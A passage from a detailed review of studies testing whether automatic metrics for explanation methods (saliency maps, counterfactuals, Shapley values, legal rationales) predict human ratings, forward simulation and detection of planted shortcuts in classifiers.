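Annotators rated sparser maps as, if anything, slightly harder to understand. This result is more damaging, because the usual argument for simple explanations is that people find them easier to follow.

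Maximum sensitivity tracks the two trust questions better than it tracks questions 5 and 6, even though questions 5 and 6 ask how much the explanation changed and should be the most closely related to it. Part of the reason may be that the metric adds noise to the whole image, while annotators saw the effects of twelve kinds of alteration, including blurring, cropping and masking. Question 6 also left little variation to predict, since all but two of the 46 pairs of method and classifier averaged above 4. The correlation with trust may arise because patchy maps both look wrong and change easily, even if annotators never thought about stability.

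### Single explanations and average scores

All these correlations compare the metric scores of single explanations with their human ratings. A researcher choosing a method needs to know whether methods with better average scores also get better average ratings. Averaging over hundreds of images removes much of the noise.

Kazmierczak and colleagues publish averages for 38 pairs of saliency method and classifier. Calculated across these pairs, the rank correlation between maximum sensitivity and the answers to question 2 is −0.65, compared with −0.30 for single maps under the same kind of noise. Differences between classifiers don't fully explain this, because the correlation is also negative within each of the three main ones: −0.39 for ResNet-50, −0.59 for a vision transformer and −0.81 for CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Their conclusion that none of the metrics is meaningfully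 related to the ratings therefore seems too pessimistic about robustness. Stability is still not enough for a good rating, since LIME's maps were among the most stable but got low to middling ratings.

Faithfulness does not improve in the same way. With the ROAD fill-in, every method's faithfulness averaged 0.02 on the vision transformer and on CLIP, so it can't be used to rank the methods on those models. On ResNet-50, LIME had the highest average faithfulness (0.15) and the lowest trust rating (2.49). FullGrad, which combines gradients from the input and the network's inner layers, tied for the lowest faithfulness (0.11) and had the highest trust rating (3.49). For sparseness, the rank correlation across the 38 pairs is −0.28, which is still in the unexpected direction but could be due to chance with so few pairs.

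### Who the raters were and what they expected

All 24 annotators lived in India and were between 19 and 37 years old, with an average age under 25. A small, trained group gives more consistent answers, but other people might rate the same heatmaps differently. People without training in explanation methods may well find them less clear.

Fifteen of the annotators also wrote down why they chose the label for some of the images and drew boxes around the parts that mattered. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that concept-based explanations got slightly higher ratings when their wording was closer to what annotators had written, which they call a potential bias. This is hardly a bias for question 1, which asks whether the explanation matches the rater's own. It matters more for questions 3 and 4, because an explanation can be clear without being the one a person expected.

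Ratings of saliency maps were visibly related to the total heat in the map and the heat outside the annotator's box, but not to the heat inside it. Annotators may therefore have responded more to a map's overall look than to whether it covered the parts they had marked.

### Can several weak metrics predict ratings together?

Even if no metric predicts ratings well alone, a combination might. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, using tabular data, where each case is a row of named features. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a classifier that calls a mushroom poisonous might have called it edible if it had not smelled of fish.

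The researchers produced 85 such explanations for classifiers of mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They recruited 167 people online to rate the explanations on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and each explanation got about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings mostly rose and fell together, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

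The seven metrics covered:

- how many features changed
- how large the changes were
- how close the altered case was to the training data
- how independent the changed features were of one another
- how confidently two classifiers assigned the new label
- how much of the model's SHAP importance the changed features carried
- a "trust score", which is high when the altered case lies much closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class.

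Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.307 (9.4% of the variance). The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1. Independence of the changed features correlated negatively with several ratings for the mushroom dataset and positively for the obesity dataset, while no metric had a significant correlation for the heart disease dataset. Some of the significant results for single datasets may be due to chance. There were 126 combinations of metric, rating and dataset, and about six would pass the 5% threshold even if no metric were related to the ratings.

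The meaning of the correlations' signs is also uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so unless the researchers reversed it, a positive correlation would mean that a higher metric value went with a worse rating. Liedeker and colleagues take the negative correlations for mushrooms to mean that people prefer fewer and smaller changes. If the scale was not reversed, these correlations would mean the opposite, though they would be just as strong.

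To test combinations of metrics, the researchers trained five types of statistical model on all 127 possible sets and measured how well each predicted ratings of explanations it had not been trained on. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the most successful type. They give the most detail on predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best random forest used three metrics and reached 0.33. With more metrics, the best result was worse. Even 0.33 probably overstates how well the metrics predict satisfaction, since it is the highest of 127 attempts.

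These failures are limited evidence that the metrics and ratings are unrelated. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, and a model trained on so few examples with up to seven metrics can easily fit noise. The ratings also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for the quality score on the four-point scale, and participants agreed only modestly. The researchers calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation within one dataset only if the correlation was at least 0.5. The results suggest that these metrics are not a close substitute for ratings, but the study could have missed a modest relationship.

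### Simple explanations and confident analysts

Sparseness did no better in a study where people had to make decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores that SHAP estimates. The versions differ in what they give the model in place of a feature when calculating that feature's contribution. For example, one uses zero, another uses the feature's average, and others draw values from real cases.

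The data were again tabular and covered maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each review with an explanation, they saw the model's risk score, short written reasons and a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They then decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were and called the explanation clear or confusing.

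The versions with the best faithfulness scores were the ones participants found most confusing. Replacing absent features with zero gave the best deletion score, but the odds of a "clear" verdict were 0.57 times those of the average version. If people called the average version clear 75% of the time, they would call this one clear about 63% of the time. A version that draws values only from cases with a particular range of model outputs had the best insertion score and the sparsest explanations, but its odds were 0.68 times the average version's. The clearest version, with odds 1.52 times the average version's, draws each absent feature separately from its usual range of values. It did not stand out on either faithfulness metric.

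Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether the metrics predicted people's answers for individual cases, after adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. No metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The sign of this last result is easy to misread because their measure of sparsity gives lower numbers to sparser explanations. The comparison between versions supports their interpretation for clarity, since people found the two sparsest versions the least clear.

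But participants always saw four features, however the weight was distributed. A sparser explanation therefore gave them just as much to read, with one long bar and three short ones instead of four of similar length. People may take that as weak evidence for a decision. The study doesn't show how they would react to an explanation with fewer features.

Confidence is also a doubtful target for a metric. Compared with showing no explanation, three of the versions clearly raised the odds of higher confidence, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6, but none reliably made decisions more accurate. A metric that predicted confidence perfectly could favour explanations that make people more confident in wrong decisions.

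### Legal experts and extracted passages

For text, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared metrics with professional judgment in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained a language model to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then extracted rationales with two methods. MaRC searches for compact passages that preserve the prediction on their own and weaken it when removed. ISR applies several feature attribution methods to each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

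They scored both methods with versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rescaled so that a higher score is better on each metric. A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. The expert judged whether the passages supported that finding and whether they were enough to establish it.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's tests |
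|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |

Of the faithfulness scores that Namazov and colleagues describe as strong, only MaRC's fit that description, since ISR's sufficiency was barely above the random baseline. MaRC is also the more informative example, because it scored best on both metrics and still failed both tests in most cases.

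The expert's main complaint was that the passages made no sense. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates cut off in the middle. A second expert, who marked passages by hand in the same ten cases, chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. This selection was much easier to follow and shorter overall, with 91 passages and 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 168 passages and 5,183 tokens for MaRC. Some of the fragments arose because the researchers allowed ISR to select passages as short as five tokens, which is rarely enough for a legal fact.

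The metrics and the expert ranked the two methods in the same order, but the preference for MaRC comes from one expert who judged two cases. The automatic tests also gave conflicting results. On ROAR, which retrains the model after removing the top-ranked words, ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention weights did better than both.

MaRC's high scores and the expert's rejection could both be justified, because a model can respond to fragments of text that no lawyer could use.

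## Do good scores mean that people understand the model better?

A rating shows what someone thinks of an explanation, not whether it taught them anything about the model. Researchers can test what people learned through forward simulation, in which people try to predict the model's output. Faithfulness metrics barely predicted the ratings that Kazmierczak and colleagues collected, but the metrics could still be useful if explanations with better scores helped people predict the output.

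### How forward simulation works

Suppose a classifier labels any animal on grass "dog" and any animal indoors "cat". A test of its heatmaps has three steps:

1. In the training trials, participants see photos with the classifier's label and a heatmap. One photo shows a cat on a lawn, the label is "dog", and the warm area covers the grass.
2. In the test trials, participants see new photos without the label and predict which label the classifier will give.
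3. The researchers count how many predictions match the classifier's labels, whether or not those labels are true. They compare the result with that of people who had the same training without heatmaps.

Someone who has noticed the grass will correctly predict that the model will label the next cat on a lawn "dog", even if they found the heatmaps strange. If the heatmaps had covered the animals' faces instead, participants might have liked them better but would probably have kept predicting "cat".

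In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the test, people see the explanation together with the input whose output they have to predict. Hase and Bansal point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that this makes the task trivial for many methods. LIME's explanations, for example, include a predicted probability, so participants could read off the answer. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the explanations during the test or by using explanations that don't reveal the output.

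Participants can also score well by naming the animal if the classifier is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs that the model got wrong half the time, so a person who always gave the true label would score only 50%.

Counterfactual simulation has two versions. Hase and Bansal ask people to predict a model's output for an edited input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants change a feature themselves to get a different output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the first version to explanations that language models write.

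### Text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students on two models. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The researchers measured how much the students' accuracy improved between the two rounds.

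Across the forward and counterfactual tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points (margin of error 9) and on the film reviews by 1 point (margin of error 10). Four other types of explanation, including one that combined all the others, produced no clear improvement on either kind of data. When the researchers grouped the results by test instead of by type of data, explanations that pointed to a similar example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by about 10 points (margin of error 9).

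That makes two clear improvements in 20 overlapping comparisons, when about one would be expected by chance. But with margins this wide, the study could also have missed a useful improvement. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out another problem with the design, that everyone worked without explanations first and with them second. So part of any improvement may come from practice.

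The students also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not clearly predict who would answer correctly in the counterfactual test. For the film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. For the census records, the range was −2.6 to 5.3. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a relationship. But the combined explanations got some of the highest ratings without clearly improving the students' predictions.

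### Two image studies with other tasks

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, showed 62 people partly hidden photos of happy and angry faces and asked which emotion each face showed. They revealed the pixels in the order a heatmap ranked them, from 5% of the image up to 60%. They also gave the same partly hidden photos to the classifier.

People recognised the emotion soonest with Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces the output back to the pixels and keeps only positive signals. They did worst with the plain gradient. The classifier's results on the same photos did not rank the methods consistently, so a researcher could not have used them to predict which heatmap people would find most helpful.

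But participants were naming the emotion, not predicting the classifier's output, so the experiment shows which heatmaps pick out the parts of a face that people need. We should expect a faithful heatmap to do that only if the classifier uses those parts too, and this classifier probably didn't. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), a longer account of the experiment, shows that the classifier was right about only 59% of the happy and angry faces, while always answering "happy" would have been right about 61%. Guided Backpropagation also tended to lead people to the same wrong answers as the classifier.

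Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether explanations help people catch a classifier's mistakes. They showed 320 laypeople a photo with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photos with the same label. Participants could see the classifier's output, so this isn't forward simulation.

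These are the average shares of correct answers. Two thirds of the photos were ones the classifier got wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photos to fool it:

| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, a heatmap made by masking the photo | 73.9% | 56.7% |
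| A map of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The classifier's heatmaps were hardly better than a map unrelated to the classifier. For dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar photos made people less accurate than no explanation, perhaps because most people can't tell similar breeds apart even when they know where to look.

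Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people made more accurate decisions when heatmaps overlapped better with human-drawn boxes. For Grad-CAM on everyday images, the correlations between three overlap scores and people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22. In the other cases they were between −0.12 and 0.07. The researchers calculated the correlations only for photos that the classifier had labelled correctly, because the boxes belong to the true label. The right answer for those photos was always that the label was correct, so the correlations can't show whether better overlap helps people notice the classifier's mistakes.

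### Six heatmaps and three tasks

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for a test of forward simulation in the strict sense. Each participant completed three rounds, each with five training photos and seven test photos. The heatmaps appeared only in training, but participants could look back at that round's training photos during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

Each participant saw only one type of explanation. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps of whatever stands out in a photo, which contain no information about the classifier. The second group controlled for the possibility that people pay more attention when a photo comes with any heatmap.

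To score a method, the researchers divided the accuracy of people who had trained with its heatmaps by the accuracy of people who had trained without any:

Utility = P(prediction matches the model, with explanations) / P(prediction matches the model, without)

In one task, people predicted the output of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. Over three rounds, people who trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 82.5% accuracy and people who trained without heatmaps averaged 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's utility, the ratio of the two, was 1.34. In the other two tasks, people predicted how a classifier would sort leaves from two plant families and how a network would label kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused.

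| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps clearly helped with the wolves and the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. The best method also depended on the task. Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit a classifier that uses a whole background, while the plain gradient can pick out the fine veins or edges of a leaf.

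Faithfulness scores did not predict these results. Colin and colleagues tried deletion, insertion and a version of faithfulness correlation, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. They suspect that the problem with the foxes was that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the network uses their shape, size or colour.

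To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked. As expected, the areas were more alike for the foxes than for the wolves and huskies. But the areas that Integrated Gradients highlighted were at least as alike for the leaves as for the foxes, and the method still clearly helped people predict the leaf classifier's decisions. So similarity is probably only part of the reason.

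### Did the metric scores differ enough?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the earlier studies may have found no link between metrics and people's performance. The explanation methods in these studies often had similar metric scores, and a small difference in faithfulness may have no visible effect on people. The methods also produced maps that looked different, so a less faithful map could have helped people more because it was easier to read.

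This is a good objection to the comparison of faces, where the three methods scored almost the same on the metric, so it had little chance of predicting which one people would do best with. It is weaker against Nguyen and colleagues' correlations, because they compared individual heatmaps from the same method, and these ranged from almost no overlap with the human box to a close match. People often made the right decision even when the overlap was very poor, probably because they could recognise the object without the heatmap.

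Differences between methods were larger in a 2025 experiment that Baer and colleagues also discuss. Its 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 kinds of object, they looked at three photos with heatmaps and estimated how often the network classified such photos correctly. They then predicted which of six new photos it would get right.

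Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics, and its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.07 against 0.13 for the other two methods. But people made the best estimates with Grad-CAM. Their average error was 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. They also predicted the new photos slightly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME, although even the Grad-CAM group was wrong about 37% of them. Trust and satisfaction did not differ clearly between the groups, so a questionnaire would not have identified the most useful map either.

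The difference in deletion scores was not small, so the first half of the objection doesn't explain this result, but the second half might. Participants saw the Grad-CAM maps on top of a clearly visible photo, the LIME maps on a faint one and the Guided Backpropagation maps on no photo at all, with the original shown separately. Grad-CAM may have done best because people could quickly see which part of the object was highlighted.

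The experiment also tested whether, among heatmaps of the same type, people made better estimates from those with better scores. They did for deletion scores with Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but people did better with less stable Grad-CAM and LIME maps, which have worse robustness scores. As with the PASTA ratings, these relationships are less certain than they appear from their p-values, because many answers concerned the same 12 kinds of object.

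### Changing only the accuracy of the explanation

Baer and colleagues separated faithfulness from appearance by making explanations that looked alike and differed only in how accurately they marked the decisive feature. They invented both the data and the "AI" so that they would know the right explanation in advance.

Each input was a line of 200 points that went up and down at random, with either a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, added at a random position. The simulated AI answered "Class A" for an added peak and "Class B" for an added valley. The random part of the line also contained peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the heatmap to know which one determined the class. The heatmap showed only where to look, so participants could see it during the test without being given the answer.

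In the most accurate version, the heatmap covered the whole decisive region. In the others, the researchers slid it sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55%. At 70%, it marked 21 of the 30 decisive points and 9 irrelevant ones next to them. The researchers added the same noise and smoothing to all four versions to make them look like the output of a real method.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw only one version. In 20 training trials, they predicted the class and then learned the AI's answer. In 20 test trials, they got no feedback. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.50.

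| Overlap with the decisive region | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

More accurate explanations helped. Compared with 100% overlap, accuracy was 0.146 lower at 70% and 0.165 lower at 55%. It was also 0.081 lower at 70% than at 85%. All three differences were statistically clear.

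The step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 0.066, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017. In a test of 20 trials, that range is about zero to three extra mistakes.

Accuracy hardly changed when overlap fell from 70% to 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more. They interpret the overall pattern as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% overlap, below which further errors in the explanation make no difference.

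The results fit a steady decline towards chance about as well as a sudden drop, so they don't show that people tolerate errors up to some point. Above 70%, the two steps were similar in size. The 70% group was already close to guessing, and a further fall of 0.10 would have put the next group well below chance, which doesn't happen when people guess.

Participants also varied in ways the averages don't show. With full overlap, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 0.75. Less accurate heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out what to do, instead of making everyone slightly worse. Participants saw equally inaccurate heatmaps in training and in the test, so we can't tell which stage lowered their scores.

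This result supports part of the objection to the earlier studies. If 50 people per group were too few to determine the effect of a 15-point difference in overlap, a study of methods with nearly equal scores could easily miss a real effect. But the result gives developers no reason to assume that a slightly better score will help users. Nobody knows where current explanation methods would fall on this scale, since a deletion score can't be converted into a percentage of overlap.

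### Predicting well without knowing the rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. With full overlap, 23 of the 51 had predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly. Someone guessing has about a 0.6% chance of doing that, so hardly any of the 23 can have been lucky. Yet only 12 of the 23 mentioned the peaks or valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern.

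Some of these people may have known what to look for without being able to say it. Others may have learned a shortcut that worked for the lines they saw. Similarly, someone could predict the lawn classifier's output very well by looking for green, and would be wrong only when a photo showed a cat on a green carpet. A person who predicts a model well on inputs like the training examples may still not know which feature it uses.

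At 85% overlap, 9 of the 17 people who named the right rule still scored below 0.80. The random part of the line may have hidden the added peak or valley in some trials, and a brief mention of "peaks" was enough to count as the right rule. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas and not the line underneath, so they may not have understood how to use the heatmap.

### When self-ratings are informative

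Participants also rated five statements, including whether they understood how the AI worked. In the full-overlap group, these ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Participants at 55% overlap did little better than chance, but 37% of them still agreed that they understood the AI, compared with 59% at full overlap.

The low correlations at 70% and 55% are partly unavoidable. Guessing on 20 questions produces a standard deviation of about 0.11 in accuracy, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the variance in those two groups, so there was little real difference in understanding for the ratings to correlate with. This doesn't explain the low correlations at 85%, where accuracy varied much more and most ratings were still unrelated to it.

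Even with full overlap, self-ratings were related to accuracy mainly among people who predicted well. Baer and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because it comes from splitting 51 people into two groups. If the finding is correct, self-ratings are least useful when an explanation is inaccurate or the user hasn't understood it, and a developer who relies on them usually won't know when this is so.

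### Why artificial lines, and what about photos and text?

Baer and colleagues chose artificial lines so that they could set the accuracy of each explanation exactly, and so that participants could not rely on what they already knew, as they can with photos. Someone who sees a photo of a dog will guess "dog" whatever the heatmap shows, which makes it hard to measure what they learned from the heatmap.

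The percentages therefore don't carry over to photos or text. If a heatmap is partly off a dog's face, most viewers will still realise that it is meant to mark the face, so they might need much less than 85% overlap. In a sentence, moving the highlighting by one word could leave the only word that matters, such as "not", unhighlighted. Real methods also make other kinds of error, such as scattering weight over many small areas.

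Prior knowledge can also keep people from understanding a model. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the simulated AI was always right, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also an accurate explanation of the task. But if a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful heatmap contradicts what people know about wolves. They suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately to see how people react. Their experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the heatmaps with 55% overlap were useless or misleading.

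## When an explanation and a person disagree, what is at fault?

A heatmap that covers the snow behind a wolf contradicts nearly everyone's idea of what makes the animal a wolf. There are three possible reasons for the disagreement:

- The model relies on a cue that people would not use, and the heatmap shows this accurately.
- The model uses the animal, but the explanation method misreports it.
- The human label answers a different question. The annotator may have outlined the wolf, for example, while the heatmap shows what made the model prefer "wolf" to "husky".

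The overlap score is low in all three cases. A developer may retrain a sound model after wrongly blaming it, or ignore a useful warning after wrongly blaming the explanation method.

### Agreement can be misleading too

If we assume for now that the human label marks the right cue, four cases remain:

| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the cue people use | The explanation matches the label, and nothing is wrong | The explanation may miss the label, and the method is at fault |
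| Model uses a shortcut | The explanation misses the label, and the model is at fault | The explanation may match the label and hide the shortcut |

The last case is the most dangerous, because few people investigate an explanation that matches human judgment. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photos "dog", relying on the dog in 70 of them and on a watermark in the corner in the other 30. One explanation method always outlines the dog, even when the classifier relied on the watermark. Another always marks what the classifier used.

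| Method | Average IoU with the human outline | Photos explained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always outlines the dog | 1.00 | 70 of 100 |
| Always marks the cue the classifier used | 0.70 | 100 of 100 |

A researcher who chooses by overlap will choose the method that never reveals the watermark. A match from that method also provides no information about whether the classifier used the dog in a given photo. The chance that it did is 70% before anyone looks at a heatmap and still 70% after a perfect match. A match from the other method raises it to 100%.

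*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that comparing explanations with people's prior knowledge tells us nothing useful about a model's inner workings. That goes slightly too far, because a match is informative once someone has shown by other means that the explanation method is faithful.

### Questions about coloured shapes

Researchers can separate the possible faults by building the data so that they know which feature the model must use. If a heatmap misses that feature, the explanation method is at fault. Baer and colleagues did this with a simulated AI and made-up heatmaps, but it also works with trained networks and real explanation methods.

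Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 simple solids placed at random on a plain grey surface. A program wrote questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For 39,761 of the questions, the answer is a property of one object, and the software that drew the scene supplies that object's exact outline. The background doesn't help answer the questions, and different questions about the same image can be about different objects, so an explanation method can't do well just by marking whatever stands out.

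They trained a network that answered 98.2% of these questions correctly. For its correct answers, they measured mass accuracy, the share of the heatmap's total value inside the outline:

| Method | On the target object | On any object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
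| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

When Integrated Gradients missed the target, it mostly marked other objects. This may not be an error, because the network has to rule out the other objects to find the tiny cyan sphere. Grad-CAM put about two thirds of its weight on the grey surface, which is harder to defend. Blur may explain some of that, since Grad-CAM's score on the target rose to 0.29 for large objects. The outlines also leave out shadows, which Arras and colleagues admit the network could use to recognise shapes.

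To check that the network used the target, they looked separately at questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores hardly changed, at 0.87 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.09 for Grad-CAM. The results conflict with the scrambled-weights test, which Grad-CAM passes and Guided Backpropagation fails.

The scores also depend on each method's settings, which Arras and colleagues chose using the benchmark itself. Integrated Gradients, for example, compares the image with a blank one. It scored 0.71 when the blank image was the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 when it was black, the original researchers' choice. A user who kept the black image could easily blame the network for a mismatch caused by this setting.

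### Birds with removable parts

Often any one of several cues is enough to identify something. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, designed artificial birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each part has several versions, and 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations serve as species. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, and each of these counts as every species that its remaining parts fit. Deleting a beak therefore produces an image like those the network was trained on, which removes the main objection to deletion metrics.

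Hesse and colleagues can work out which sets of parts identify each species. Suppose only one species has both a red beak and a forked tail, and its combination of wings and feet is also unique. A network could recognise this species from either pair. One of the benchmark's scores therefore compares the explanation with whichever identifying set it matches best. An explanation that marks the beak and tail gets full marks, even if the network used the wings and feet.

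To catch such errors, Hesse and colleagues also remove one part at a time and record how far the network's output for the species drops. They then compare the explanation's ranking of the parts with a ranking by size of drop. This comparison assumes that each part acts on its own, which they acknowledge need not be true. If either of two pairs of parts is enough to identify the species, removing the beak from one pair may barely change the output even though the network uses the beak.

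Across 24 combinations of network and explanation method, the methods tended to find the important parts but ranked their importance poorly. The methods' relative accuracy also changed from one network to another, so a method that is accurate for one network may be inaccurate for another.

One of the networks, ProtoPNet, has a built-in explanation. It classifies an image by comparing its patches with patches from training images, and it displays the matching pairs. Of 1,000 patches, only 51% touched the same body part as their counterpart, and 26.3% touched none of the five parts. It is hard to say whether the network or the display is at fault. The comparisons are part of the network's calculation, so the network may respond to similarities that people would not recognise, or the display may put the patches in the wrong place.

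These results cast doubt on a shortcut that doesn't require planting anything. Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, used ProtoPNet's maps as the answer key for other explanation methods on images of lymph node tissue. SmoothGrad and Occlusion overlapped with these maps most, and LIME and Deconvolution least. But the other methods explained different networks from the ProtoPNets, so a mismatch could just mean that two networks used different parts of the tissue.

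### Hospital tags on X-rays

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts instead of legitimate cues. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort X-rays by age group. They also used stripes and blurred backgrounds as shortcuts, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photos of dog breeds.

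To find out whether a network used the tag, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these images switched to the tag's class. They used networks as controls if fewer than 10% of the images switched for each of the three cues.

For a network that relies on the tag, the ideal heatmap marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the real heatmaps were to this ideal, treating 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. All of these images contained the tag:

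| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the maps in the two cases were almost indistinguishable, and with the plain gradient, they highlighted the tag more strongly for networks that ignored it. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Adding or removing the tag and checking whether the output changes is a better test, but people will only think to run it if they already suspect that the network uses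 the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. Warning participants about possible spurious cues did not change either median. Only one group clearly rejected these classifiers, with a median of 2. Its members had received the warning and saw scores from TCAV, which tests how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

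This is much less encouraging than the wolf and husky experiment, where nearly all the students noticed the snow. But snow is easy to spot, and those students had also seen wrong predictions, which probably made them look for a reason. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected.

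### An accurate network may ignore the planted feature

Planting a feature in the data does not guarantee that the network will use it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. If the answer key had included the central objects, a faithful heatmap would have scored lower for leaving them out.

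*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) solves this by weakening the other cues first. Suppose we label photos of animals "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin, then add a small mark to every photo labelled "dog". The animals no longer predict the label, so a network that ignores the marks will be right about half the time on new photos. A network that is right 95% of the time must use the marks. The network's accuracy doesn't show how much each part of a mark matters, and few people would want to deploy a network trained on random labels.

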